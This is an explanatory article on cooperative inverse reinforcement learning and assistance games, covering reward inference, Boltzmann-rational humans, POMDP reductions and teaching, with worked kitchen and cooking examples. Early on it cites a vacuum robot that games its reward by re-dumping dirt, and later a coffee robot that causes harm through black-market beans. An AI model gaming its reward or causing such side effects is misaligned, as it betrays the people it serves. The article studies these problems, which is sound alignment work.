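# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: how an AI can infer human objectives while both are acting

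## From watching people to working with them

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a person and an AI system that act in the same environment and for the same reward, although only the person knows what the reward is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) as a formal statement of the value alignment problem, the problem of getting an autonomous system to pursue what people actually want. Later researchers mostly call the model an assistance game. The motivation for CIRL is that people are bad at writing down their own objectives. One of the paper's examples, from a standard AI textbook, is a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The robot can earn the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

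In an assistance game, the machine has to infer the objective from the person's behaviour while both of them are acting, because nobody programs it in. The idea builds on older tools from decision theory and machine learning, which a single example set in a kitchen can introduce.

### Decisions over time

Suppose a household robot makes its owner's coffee every morning. The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). At any moment the kitchen is in some state: the filter machine is ready, the pot is full, the machine has jammed, or the owner has her cup. In each state the robot picks an action. It can start the machine, pour from a full pot, or make a cup of instant coffee. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. Say the machine fills the pot nine times in ten and otherwise jams and trips the fuse, leaving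 no hot water for instant coffee either. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. If the machine is ready today, it doesn't matter whether it jammed yesterday.

A reward function attaches a number to each action in each state. Here, pouring a filter cup earns 10, serving instant earns 6, and everything else earns 0. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 one step away counts as 9 now. A policy is a rule that names an action for every state, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected discounted sum

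E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and the action at step t. Starting the machine earns nothing at once, but with probability 0.9 it leads to a cup worth 10 one step later, which comes to 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. Instant earns 6 immediately, so the optimal policy starts the machine. For a more impatient owner, with γ = 0.6, the same sum gives 5.4 and instant wins.

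The figures 8.1 and 6 are the values of the two actions. An action's value, usually written Q(s, a), is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that a state with little immediate reward can still have a high value if good states usually follow it, and the same is true of an action such as pressing the start button.

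### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function and looks for good behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), as posed in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The inputs are the environment (states, actions, transition rule and discount factor), a record of what somebody did there, and a family of candidate reward functions, which usually share one formula and differ only in its reward parameters, θ. The output is the θ that best explains the record or, in Bayesian versions, a probability for every θ.

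Copying an expert's behaviour is simpler than inferring the expert's objective, but an inferred objective can guide a robot in situations the expert never demonstrated. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A robot that only copies turns has no guidance at an intersection the expert never visited, but if it has learned to prefer high speed limits and few stop signs, it can plan a route through streets that weren't in any demonstration.

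But behaviour rarely singles out one reward function. In the kitchen example, suppose a filter cup is worth θ to the owner and an instant cup is worth 6. The robot sees her start the machine every morning. If she is choosing optimally, 0.81 × θ is at least 6, so θ is at least about 7.4. Her choices set no upper limit on θ, so a value of 8,000 fits them as well as a value of 8.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate three causes of this ambiguity. The first is that a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, so no observation can exclude it. The second is that rescaling a reward function or adding a constant to it doesn't change the optimal behaviour, so rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) over four states lead to the same behaviour as rewards of (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). The third is limited evidence, where the candidate reward functions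 would lead to different choices in some situations, but the person has never faced one of them.

For an assistant, the most important cause of ambiguity is limited evidence. Ambiguity is harmless as long as every remaining candidate reward has the same optimal policies as the true one, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes in passing. It becomes a problem when circumstances change. Suppose the coffee machine ages and now jams half the time. Starting it is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 × θ, which is 3.6 for an owner with θ = 8 and 6.75 for one with θ = 15. Instant coffee is now the better choice for the first owner but not for the second. The robot could not have learned which owner it works for by watching either of them use the machine for months before it started jamming. Amin and Singh propose watching the same person in several environments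 chosen to narrow down the reward. They prove that if the observer can set the transition rule freely, a small number of such experiments recovers everything about the reward that behaviour can reveal.

### Choices that are only roughly optimal

People also make mistakes. According to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), IRL research soon dropped the perfectly rational human for a noisily rational one, and several groups with different motives arrived at the same formula:

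P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ available in state s. A person who chooses this way is Boltzmann-rational. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she takes only optimal actions. In between, the odds of a mistake fall exponentially with how much worse it is than the best action, so serious mistakes are much rarer than minor ones.

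*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) traces the Boltzmann formula to work by Luce in 1959. One justification for it, in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), starts from a person who does well enough on average without being perfect. Of all the probability distributions that meet this condition, the Boltzmann distribution has the maximum entropy, so it adds no further assumptions about how she chooses. That is a good reason to use it as a default, but weaker evidence that people behave this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to an alternative, random-utility models, which are common in marketing research. In these models, a person picks the best option after random noise has disturbed her sense of what each is worth. The 2023 paper adds that the Boltzmann formula doesn't account for the effort of working out what an option is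 worth.

With the formula, the robot can learn from each morning by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each θ by the probability of the observed action under that θ and then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Take two candidates, θ = 10 and θ = 6, equally likely at first, and set β = 1. For θ = 10, starting the machine is worth 8.1 and instant 6, so the formula gives a probability of 0.89 that the owner starts the machine. For θ = 6, starting it is worth only 4.86, and the probability is 0.24. If she starts it, the probability of θ = 10 rises from 0.5 to

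(0.5 × 0.89) / (0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.24) = 0.79.

| Morning | The owner's choice | Its probability if θ = 10 | Its probability if θ = 6 | Probability of θ = 10 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | filter machine | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.79 |
| 2 | filter machine | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.93 |
| 3 | instant | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

The third morning shows why the robot's model allows for noise in the owner's choices. A robot that assumed perfect rationality would have ruled out θ = 6 after the first cup and been certain that θ = 10. But a perfectly rational owner with θ = 10 would never choose instant, so when the owner chose it on the third morning, applying Bayes' rule would have meant dividing zero by zero.

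### Hidden states and beliefs

In an MDP the robot always sees the state, but in practice it often cannot. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the decision-maker receives only observations, and a rule gives the probability of each observation in each state. The robot acts on a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states given everything it has done and observed. For example, if the coffee pot is opaque, the robot may have to rely on an indicator light that comes on 95 per cent of the time when the pot is full and 20 per cent of the time when the machine has jammed.

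The robot updates its belief in two steps. First it applies the transition rule, which gives a full pot probability 0.9 after the robot starts the machine. Then it weights each possibility by how likely the observation would be if that possibility were true. If the light comes on, the belief in a full pot rises to 0.855 / (0.855 + 0.02), or about 0.98. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) relies throughout on the classic result that the optimal policy depends on the history of actions and observations only through the current belief, so the robot doesn't need to store that history. POMDPs are still far harder to solve than MDPs, because a policy needs an action for every possible belief.

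What a person wants can also be treated as a hidden state. Hadfield-Menell makes θ a part of the state that never changes and that no sensor can read. The person's actions are the observations, and the Boltzmann formula gives their probabilities. The last column of the table is the robot's belief about θ, which it can use to decide what to do on the fourth morning if it has to do the job. Starting the machine has an expected value of 0.66 × 8.1 + 0.34 × 4.86, or about 7.0, compared with 6 for instant. The robot should keep starting the machine until its belief in θ = 10 drops below about 35 per cent.

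### Two flaws in learning by watching

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in the simple alignment method that all this suggests, in which a robot watches people, infers their reward function and maximises it.

The first problem arises if the robot adopts the reward function it infers as its own. People's behaviour, especially in the morning, shows that they want coffee, so a robot using IRL this way would learn to get coffee for itself. In the paper's words, "We don't want the robot to want coffee!" This is easy to fix. The robot's objective is always to maximize the human's reward, and learning changes only its estimate of what that reward is. In the kitchen example, the reward of 10 comes when the owner gets her cup, whoever poured it.

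The second flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person is doing the task efficiently, and efficient behaviour is often a poor lesson. If someone briskly makes a cup of coffee while a robot watches, the robot sees one smooth run and little else. Someone who wanted the robot to learn would explain the steps, show it where the spare supplies are, and warn it about leaving the pot on the heat. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making a cup under supervision, even if its first attempts were bad. Standard IRL allows none of this, because it treats the person's actions as attempts to get coffee and gives the robot no actions at all while it learns.

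Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example of how little efficient behaviour can reveal. A person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. Two blocks are already stacked. The first shape requires the next block to go beside the stack, while for the second, beside and on top are equally good. Suppose the first shape is the right one, but the robot starts with only a 25 per cent belief in it. The robot also assumes that the person builds with perfect efficiency and ignores the robot. The person places a block beside the stack. A builder of the first shape would always do this and a builder of the second would do it half the time, so the odds double from 1:3 to 2:3 and the belief rises to 40 per cent. The robot still favours the second shape and completes it with the next block. Placing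 the block on top would have been worse for the person, since only a builder of the second shape does that. Whenever the initial belief in the first shape is below one third, the person has no move that prevents the wrong result. Assuming a more rational person does not help, because perfect efficiency is already the limit as β goes to infinity, and it gives only 40 per cent.

The example is tiny and was chosen to show the effect. But the same arithmetic applies wherever actions that are efficient for one goal are also efficient for another, which must be common in real tasks. It would help if the robot's inference accounted for why the person chose this action while the robot was watching.

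### The economists' version of the problem

The alignment problem resembles what economists call a principal–agent problem, in which one party (the principal, say an employer) delegates decisions to another (the agent, say an employee) and must find incentives that make the agent serve the principal's interests. Researchers who study assistance games use "principal" for a person on whose behalf the assistant acts, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also borrow the economists' vocabulary. But they point out that human agents have desires of their own, whereas a robot, in their view, does not, and misalignment arises entirely because the principal knows something that the robot doesn't. If designers could write down the correct reward function, they could program it in and wouldn't need to offer the robot incentives.

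Even among people, conflicting desires alone are not enough to cause a principal–agent problem. When principal and agent have the same information, the principal can in theory write a contract under which a self-interested agent does what she wants. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) therefore calls competing incentives neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal–agent problem. Missing information is central in both fields, but in the robot's case there is no conflict of interest.

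Economists also assume that real contracts leave things out, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) treats a faulty reward function as the counterpart of an incomplete contract. Hadfield-Menell illustrates this, too, with a coffee robot. Its owner writes down a ranking of drinks, and to free up money for better brewing equipment, the robot finds black-market beans from growers who wreck the environment. The ranking included no penalty for that. The problem comes from a gap between what the owner wrote and what she cares about, not from ill will.

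All of this assumes that a robot ends up with the objective its designers give it. If training can leave a system with aims that nobody chose, a better comparison is the economists' agent, which has interests of its own. The assistance game leaves out that possibility and focuses on what the robot doesn't know about the human's objective.

If the robot's only problem is missing information, it makes little sense to restrict it to watching. In classical IRL, the learner only watches and cannot influence the person it learns from. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, describe a case where this cannot work, in which a person crosses a maze whose doors only the robot can open. The robot has to guess the destination while it is already opening doors, and every door it opens changes where the person can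 go and therefore what the robot sees next. A person who knows that the robot is watching and will act on what it sees also has a reason to choose actions partly to inform it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training AI assistants, mostly leaves out this interaction. It optimises for people's approval of individual outputs, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac object that such approval tends not to reflect the later consequences of each decision. *AssistanceZero* (2025) tests an interactive approach in the video game Minecraft, with an assistant that helps a person construct a building without knowing in advance what it is. In a study, human players needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than when they built alone.

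## The game and its basic theorems

An assistance game adds a second player to a Markov decision process. Hadfield-Menell illustrates it with a person and an assistant who cook together. The person wants either a sandwich, which takes two units of bread and one of meat, or tomato soup, which takes one unit of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. In each round, the person and the assistant each prepare one unit of an ingredient or do nothing. Formally, the game has eight elements, in which H stands for the human and A for the assistant.

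| Element | What it is | In the cooking game |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world | how many units of each ingredient are ready (0, 1 or 2), so 27 states |
| Aᴴ | the person's actions | prepare bread, meat or tomatoes, or do nothing |
| Aᴬ | the assistant's actions | the same four |
| T | the transition rule, which depends on both actions | each prepared unit adds one to the count |
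| Θ | the possible reward parameters θ | sandwich, soup |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ) | the shared reward | 1 when the dish she wants is complete, otherwise 0 |
| P₀ | the prior over starting states and θ | nothing prepared, each dish equally likely |
| γ | the discount factor | say 0.9 |

The game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn at random from P₀. Only the person sees θ, but both players know P₀. In each round, both players see the current state, act simultaneously, and then see each other's action. The pair earns the reward, and the transition rule produces the next state. θ stays the same throughout. In some later versions, including the one Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use, the person moves first in each round and the assistant sees her action before responding.

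The reward counts as the assistant's payoff, but the assistant doesn't observe it. Its policy πᴬ chooses an action from the history of states and actions alone. The person's policy πᴴ uses the same history and θ. A policy pair is worth

J(πᴴ, πᴬ) = E[ R(s₀, a₀ᴴ, a₀ᴬ; θ) + γ R(s₁, a₁ᴴ, a₁ᴬ; θ) + γ² R(s₂, a₂ᴴ, a₂ᴬ; θ) + … ]

where the expectation also averages over θ. An optimal pair is one that makes J as large as possible. If the person cooks alone, a sandwich takes her three rounds and soup takes four, so J is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.729, or about 0.77. Now let the assistant prepare bread and then meat, whatever she wants, while she adds either the second unit of bread or the two of tomatoes. Both dishes are ready in the second round and J is 0.9. No pair can do better, because two cooks cannot prepare three units in one round.

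Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the shared reward alone gives the person a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn whenever doing so would raise J, even though the formula has no term for teaching or learning.

### The coordinator

Computing an optimal pair of policies looks very hard at first. Assistance games are decentralised POMDPs, in which several players pursue one reward and each may have private observations. A player's best action then depends on what the others have seen, on what they think this player has seen, and so on. The number of possible policies also grows very quickly with the number of decisions. A player who makes one of two observations after each step can reach the tenth decision with 512 different histories. A policy must specify an action for each of these and for every earlier history, 1,023 in all, so with two actions to choose from there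 are 2¹⁰²³ possible policies. Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2000 that decentralised POMDPs are NEXP-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. General algorithms for them take doubly exponential time.

Assistance games are easier because the only private information is θ, which the person learns at the start. Both players see every state and action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues exploit this with a construction by Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, in which a coordinator sees only what both players see. Each round, the coordinator gives each player a rule for turning private information into an action. The assistant has no private information, so its rule is an action, such as "prepare bread". The person's rule is a table with one action for every θ, such as "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". She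 takes the action listed for her θ.

The coordinator is a single decision-maker who doesn't know θ, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP. Each hidden state pairs a world state with a value of θ, which gives |S|·|Θ| hidden states, or 27 × 2 = 54 in the cooking game. In a general decentralised POMDP, the hidden state would also have to include every player's private history, which gets longer each round.

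The best value in the POMDP is also the best value in the game, because any policy in one can be reproduced in the other. A coordinator can imitate any policy pair by issuing, after each shared history, the action that πᴬ would choose and a table of the actions that πᴴ would choose for each θ. Conversely, the two players can carry out any coordinator's policy without a coordinator. Both have seen the whole shared history, so each can work out what the instructions would have been and follow its own part.

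The reduction increases the number of actions. The coordinator chooses one of |Aᴬ| actions for the assistant and one of |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ| tables for the person. There are 4 × 4² = 64 combined actions with two recipes and 16,384 with six. A later method avoids searching through all the tables, but the problem is still a POMDP.

### Why a belief is enough

As in any POMDP, the coordinator needs to keep track only of its current belief, and because it sees the world state, that belief only has to cover θ. The assistant has seen exactly what the coordinator has seen, so it holds the same belief. It follows that some optimal policy pair has the form

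πᴬ(s, b) and πᴴ(s, b, θ)

where b is the assistant's belief about θ. After ten rounds of cooking, the two players could have produced about a trillion different sequences of actions. The assistant can forget which one occurred and keep the current state and a single number, the probability that she wants a sandwich. The person needs that number too, since it tells her what the assistant has yet to find out. She can calculate it, because everything the assistant has observed happened in front of her.

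How much the person's action shifts the assistant's belief depends on how likely that action is under πᴴ for each θ. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify this dependence on her whole policy as a distinctive feature of assistance games. Suppose she prepares bread in the first round. If her rule is to start with bread for a sandwich and tomatoes for soup, the assistant's probability that she wants a sandwich rises from 0.5 to 1. If she picks at random among the ingredients her dish needs, she picks bread with probability 1/2 for a sandwich and 1/3 for soup, so the assistant's probability rises only to 0.6. If she always starts with bread, whichever dish she wants, it stays at 0.5. The assistant therefore needs to know which rule she is following to update its belief correctly.

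### An agreement nobody has made

The optimal pair is the best that the person and the assistant could do if they had agreed on both policies before she learned θ. Real people have no such agreement with their machines. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that computing an optimal pair is not the same as solving the game, and that programming both players to follow one plan is "clearly infeasible in reality". They suggest that the optimal pair might still help train people to be better teachers.

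In the cooking game, a good plan can fail if the players haven't agreed on it. Suppose the assistant prepares bread and then meat, as before, but the person doesn't know this and starts her sandwich with the meat. In the second round she adds the missing bread while the assistant adds more meat. Both acted sensibly, but the result matches neither recipe.

Even when each policy is a best response to the other, the pair may not be optimal. Hadfield-Menell proves this with a navigation game. A person guides a robot through an area where lava makes no difference, and the robot must then choose by itself between a region with lava and a region without. The person is equally likely to want lava or to want to avoid it, and she has two equally good routes for the demonstration. If she picks a route at random, the robot learns nothing about her preference and must guess. If the robot guesses, she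 has no reason to prefer either route. Neither can improve the outcome alone, even though the robot is right only half the time. If both used a code in which one route means "lava" and the other "no lava", the robot would always be right. The opposite code works just as well, but if she uses one and the robot uses the other, the robot is wrong every time.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), shows how well two players can do in a simplified game if they have to develop such a code as they play. Each round has a new θ. The person acts, and the assistant responds to her action. Unlike in the original game, the assistant also sees the reward.

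Finding good policies can be hard even when the game lasts a single round and one planner chooses both players' policies. Suppose a person may want any of a hundred songs but can only press one of three buttons, and each of the assistant's playlists contains some of the songs. The assistant's policy assigns a playlist to each button, and the pair's score is the share of songs that the three playlists cover. Choosing a few sets that together cover the most items is a well-known hard problem. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use this to prove that it is NP-hard to find policy pairs guaranteed to earn more than a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible reward. This result concerns the worst case, and particular games can be much easier.

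Within that limit, the two players can learn to coordinate through repeated play, without agreeing on a plan beforehand. The person's algorithm makes a plan for both players, changes it rarely, and carries out her half. The assistant runs a separate learning algorithm for each action she might take and learns its own half from the rewards. Their average shortfall from 63 per cent of the reward from the best fixed pair of strategies goes to zero, but halving it takes about sixteen times as many rounds. If the two share a code for announcing new plans, four times as many rounds are enough.

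So the person and the AI need no common plan, but the person has to follow a prescribed learning algorithm, and few people would. The guarantee also requires that the sequence of wants doesn't depend on how the two play. An adversary who picks each new θ after watching them can defeat any learning algorithm. With three possible wants and two signals, the adversary can make them lose at least one sixth of a point per round compared with the best fixed pair of strategies, however long they practise.

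### Treating the person as part of the environment

A simpler approach takes the person's policy as given instead of choosing it. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) defines a solution of an assistance game relative to such a policy, which might be the Boltzmann formula or a model fitted to data. The person's actions then become events in the environment with known probabilities, like the coffee machine jamming. This leaves a POMDP for the assistant alone, and its solution is the assistant's best response to the given policy. In the cooking game, the decision-maker now has 4 actions to consider instead of 64.

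The idea predates the name "assistance game". *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) defines a hidden-goal MDP, in which a person has one of a finite set of goals, such as a dish to cook or a computer folder to open. The person takes turns acting with an assistant that cannot see the goal. The person's policy is part of the definition and "need not be optimal in any sense". For any fixed goal, the assistant faces an ordinary MDP, so a hidden-goal MDP is a collection of MDPs with the same states, and the assistant has to act without knowing which one it is in.

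In the worst case, this problem is as hard as a general POMDP. Fern and colleagues prove that finding the best policy over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, the same class as for general POMDPs, even when the environment contains no randomness. Their proof uses a game in which the person's actions are coin flips that reveal nothing about the goal, so the assistant must find a plan that works for every goal and every sequence of flips. They call such cases pathological and also study a model in which the person is competent alone, accepts help whenever it is useful, and never suffers from help that isn't. In that model, an assistant that plans only for the current step does nearly as well as one that knows the goal. Suppose each goal fixes what the person does, and the assistant always prepares for her most likely next action. Whenever it guesses wrong, she has done something it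 considered at most 50 per cent likely, which rules out goals that held at least half of the remaining probability. With sixteen equally likely folders, it can be wrong at most four times. In tests with people in two game-like environments, assistants built on the general framework substantially reduced the work the participants had to do.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat Fern's model as a special case of theirs in which θ encodes a goal. They name as the key difference that the person in Fern's model has a fixed policy and so cannot decide to teach.

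### Acting before the objective is known

Even with the person's policy fixed, the assistance game differs from the usual way of using a learned reward, which is to gather evidence, settle on an estimate of θ and only then start work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe that procedure as an assistance game with two phases. No more evidence arrives in the second phase, so the assistant can do no better than maximise the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by its belief in each. Learning first is therefore one of the policies open to an assistant in the full game. Given the same prior and the same model of the person, the best assistance policy is at least as good as the best policy that learns first, and Shah and colleagues show that it can be better.

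An assistant that acts while it learns can start on the parts of a task that don't depend on what it doesn't know. Bread and meat go into both dishes. Suppose the person's first ingredient always reveals her choice, bread for a sandwich and tomatoes for soup. An assistant that waits for this evidence before preparing anything finishes the sandwich in the second round but the soup only in the third, so J is 0.855. If it prepares bread while it watches, it finishes either dish in the second round and J is the full 0.9.

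Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give two everyday examples. A taxi driver without a passenger waits where many likely customers are close by, and an empty restaurant prepares for a range of orders. They study a game in which the assistant learns nothing about θ until the person reveals it completely at some random moment. If this happens with the same probability p at every step, the POMDP turns into an ordinary MDP, which is far easier to solve. Before the revelation, the assistant should maximise the reward

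R′(s) = (1 − p) E[R(s; θ)] + p E[V*(s; θ)]

with discount factor (1 − p)γ. Here V*(s; θ) is the value of behaving optimally from state s once θ is known, and both expectations average over θ. The first term is what the state is worth on average now, and the second measures how good a starting point it is for whatever the person turns out to want. The driver earns nothing while waiting, so only the second term matters.

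An assistant that commits to one guess about the goal can lose this flexibility. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two assistants in a puzzle game with locked doors, keys and gems. One repeatedly takes the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals it considers possible. The other draws one goal at random from its belief and follows the best plan for that goal. In a puzzle where the quickest plan for the likeliest goal would have made another goal unreachable, the first assistant kept both goals reachable, while the second was less safe. In another puzzle, where the inferences about the goal were inaccurate, the first assistant failed and the second sometimes helped.

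The other advantage concerns questions. If the assistant's actions include asking and the person's include answering, the value of a perfect answer is

E[ max Q(a; θ) ] − max E[ Q(a; θ) ]

where each maximum is over the assistant's actions a and each expectation is over θ. The first term is what the assistant can expect if it learns θ and then picks the best action, and the second is what it can expect if it picks now. Take the coffee robot after its third morning, when its belief that a filter cup is worth 10 to its owner, and not 6, stands at 0.66 and it expects about 7.0 from starting the machine. If it asked, it would start the machine in the first case (8.1) and make instant in the second (6), for an average of about 7.4. The question is worth asking if the bother to the owner costs less than 0.39. A morning earlier, with the belief at 0.93, the same answer would have been worth only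 0.08. And if the instant coffee has run out, it is worth nothing, because the robot will start the machine whatever she says. A system that wants an accurate estimate of θ before it acts would still have a reason to ask.

The timing of questions also matters. The cooking assistant doesn't need to ask anything in the first round, since it will prepare bread in any case, and by the second round the person may have answered the question by reaching for the tomatoes. *AssistanceZero* makes a related point about coding tools that complete a programmer's text. An assistant's actions should complement its user's, and predicting the user's next action doesn't achieve that.

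Learning the reward first splits one hard problem into two easier ones, and it lets designers inspect the estimated reward before any machine acts on it. An assistant that learns and acts at once gives them no such opportunity, and it relies on its model of the person for as long as it works.

### Letting the assistant commit first

Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, remove the need for a prior agreement by changing the order of play. At the start of each episode, the assistant commits to a policy. The person sees that policy and responds with her own, and both follow their policies until the episode ends. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. The person no longer has to guess what the assistant will do. If she responds perfectly, the best policy the assistant could commit to earns as much as the best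 jointly planned pair. If she responds imperfectly, for example in a Boltzmann-rational way, the pair may earn less.

The assistant can't pick that policy at the outset because it depends on θ, which the assistant has to learn over successive episodes. Committing to a policy first lets it shape the environment in which the person acts. When its job is to open doors in a maze, for example, the assistant in effect designs the maze for each episode, watches how the person walks through it, and designs the next one to narrow down what she wants. Amin and Singh similarly proposed observing one person in several environments, but here the assistant runs the experiments while also trying to help. In tests on mazes and randomly generated MDPs, Kleine Büning and colleagues found that this approach gave the assistant a much better estimate of the reward than standard IRL did.

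The model requires the person to know the assistant's policy before she acts, which is realistic for a few doors but much less so for a complicated machine. It otherwise requires very little of her. The assistant's policy is fixed for the whole episode, so nothing she does can change its behaviour before the episode ends, and she plans each episode for its own sake. Only the assistant deliberately gathers information.

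## How people teach and assistants interpret

An assistant may learn little about a person's objective from watching them act efficiently, so the person may do better with a slightly wasteful action from which the assistant can learn more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues work out this trade-off in a game small enough to solve by hand.

### Paperclips and staples

In one game, a person and an assistant make office supplies. The person goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The assistant sees what she made and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each, and the game ends. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Only she knows θ, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and the assistant initially considers all values equally likely.

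Suppose she ignores the assistant and makes whichever items are worth most on their own, a policy called demonstration by expert. She makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. One of each is equally good only when θ = 0.5. The assistant's best response to this policy is ordinary IRL. If it sees two staples, it infers that θ lies between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. It then expects 90 × 0.75 = 67.5 from making 90 staples and 50 from making 50 of each, so it makes staples. If it sees one of each, it infers that θ = 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which is worth 50, compared with 45 for 90 of one kind.

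Now suppose she takes these responses into account. If she makes two staples, the assistant adds 90 more, for a total of 92(1 − θ). If she makes one of each, the assistant adds 50 of each, and the total is 51 whatever θ is. She is indifferent where

92(1 − θ) = 51

which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the threshold on the paperclip side is 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these two values she should make one of each. At θ = 0.49, for example, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so she gives up 0.02. In return, the assistant makes 50 of each, worth 50, when it would otherwise have made 90 staples, worth 45.9. She gains about 4.

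The assistant has no reason to change its responses when it learns that she is doing this, so each policy is a best response to the other. One of each now means that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, but the average is still 0.5. Two staples now mean that θ is below 0.446, which makes staples look even better.

Across all values of θ, expert demonstration yields an average of 69 and teaching about 69.27. The improvement is small because teaching changes her choice for only 11 per cent of the possible values. But little more could be gained, since even an assistant that knew θ from the start would raise the average only to 69.28.

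The example proves that in some games where the person demonstrates and the assistant then works alone, expert demonstration is not the person's best response to an assistant that expects it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to demonstrate in whatever way teaches fastest.

### Instructive demonstrations on a grid

In larger tasks there are too many possible demonstrations to compare them all. For rewards that are a weighted sum of features, with θ as the weights, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose an approximate rule. The person picks the path τ that maximises

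φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path, and φ_θ is the average total the assistant would expect from someone with weights θ. The first term is the reward she collects during the demonstration. The second term penalises paths that would suggest the wrong weights, and η sets how much this matters to her.

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested the rule in a simulation, with a program playing the person. The program steered a robot across a grid for the first half of the time. The robot then started again from a random square and moved by itself. The reward landscape had either 3 or 10 features, each a hill or a hollow around a known point. The robot learned by maximum-entropy IRL, which applies the Boltzmann formula to whole paths. For each of 500 randomly drawn values of θ, the program gave both an expert demonstration and an instructive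 one.

The main measure was regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its inferred θ rather than the true one. Regret was significantly lower after instructive demonstrations than after expert ones, with both 3 and 10 features. In one example, the expert demonstration went straight to the highest hill and stayed there, so the robot learned little beyond that hill's location. The instructive demonstration also visited a second hill, which helps a robot that may have to start from anywhere.

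Teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderate amount of noise in the demonstration. If it expected random movement, it could learn nothing from any path. If it expected perfect behaviour, many values of θ predicted the same optimal path, so the teacher had no way to show it which value was true.

### What people do when they teach

Real people also change their behaviour when they teach. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, compared people who were performing a task with people who were showing it to somebody else. In their model, a teacher who knows the reward function R chooses a demonstration j with probability proportional to

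P(R | j)^α

where P(R | j) is the belief in R that an observer would form on the assumption that the demonstrator was merely doing the task. The exponent α sets how strongly the teacher favours the most informative demonstrations. The same reasoning explains why 2, 18 and 202 are better examples of even numbers than 2, 2 and 2. A random draw is equally likely to produce either set, but the second could easily suggest that the concept is "the number 2".

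In the first experiment, 59 people moved across a grid towards one of three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, while others, the teachers, earned one based on how well a partner did after watching them. For two of the goals, one route made it clearer which goal the person was heading for. Teachers took that route 1.8 times out of three on average, and people who were just doing the task took it about once. In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or took away two points. Teachers wandered over several safe colours and often doubled back. They revisited squares 1.4 times on average, compared with 0.1 times for people who were just doing the task, but won as many points. A standard IRL algorithm recovered the rewards more accurately from the teachers' paths, even though it made no allowance for teaching.

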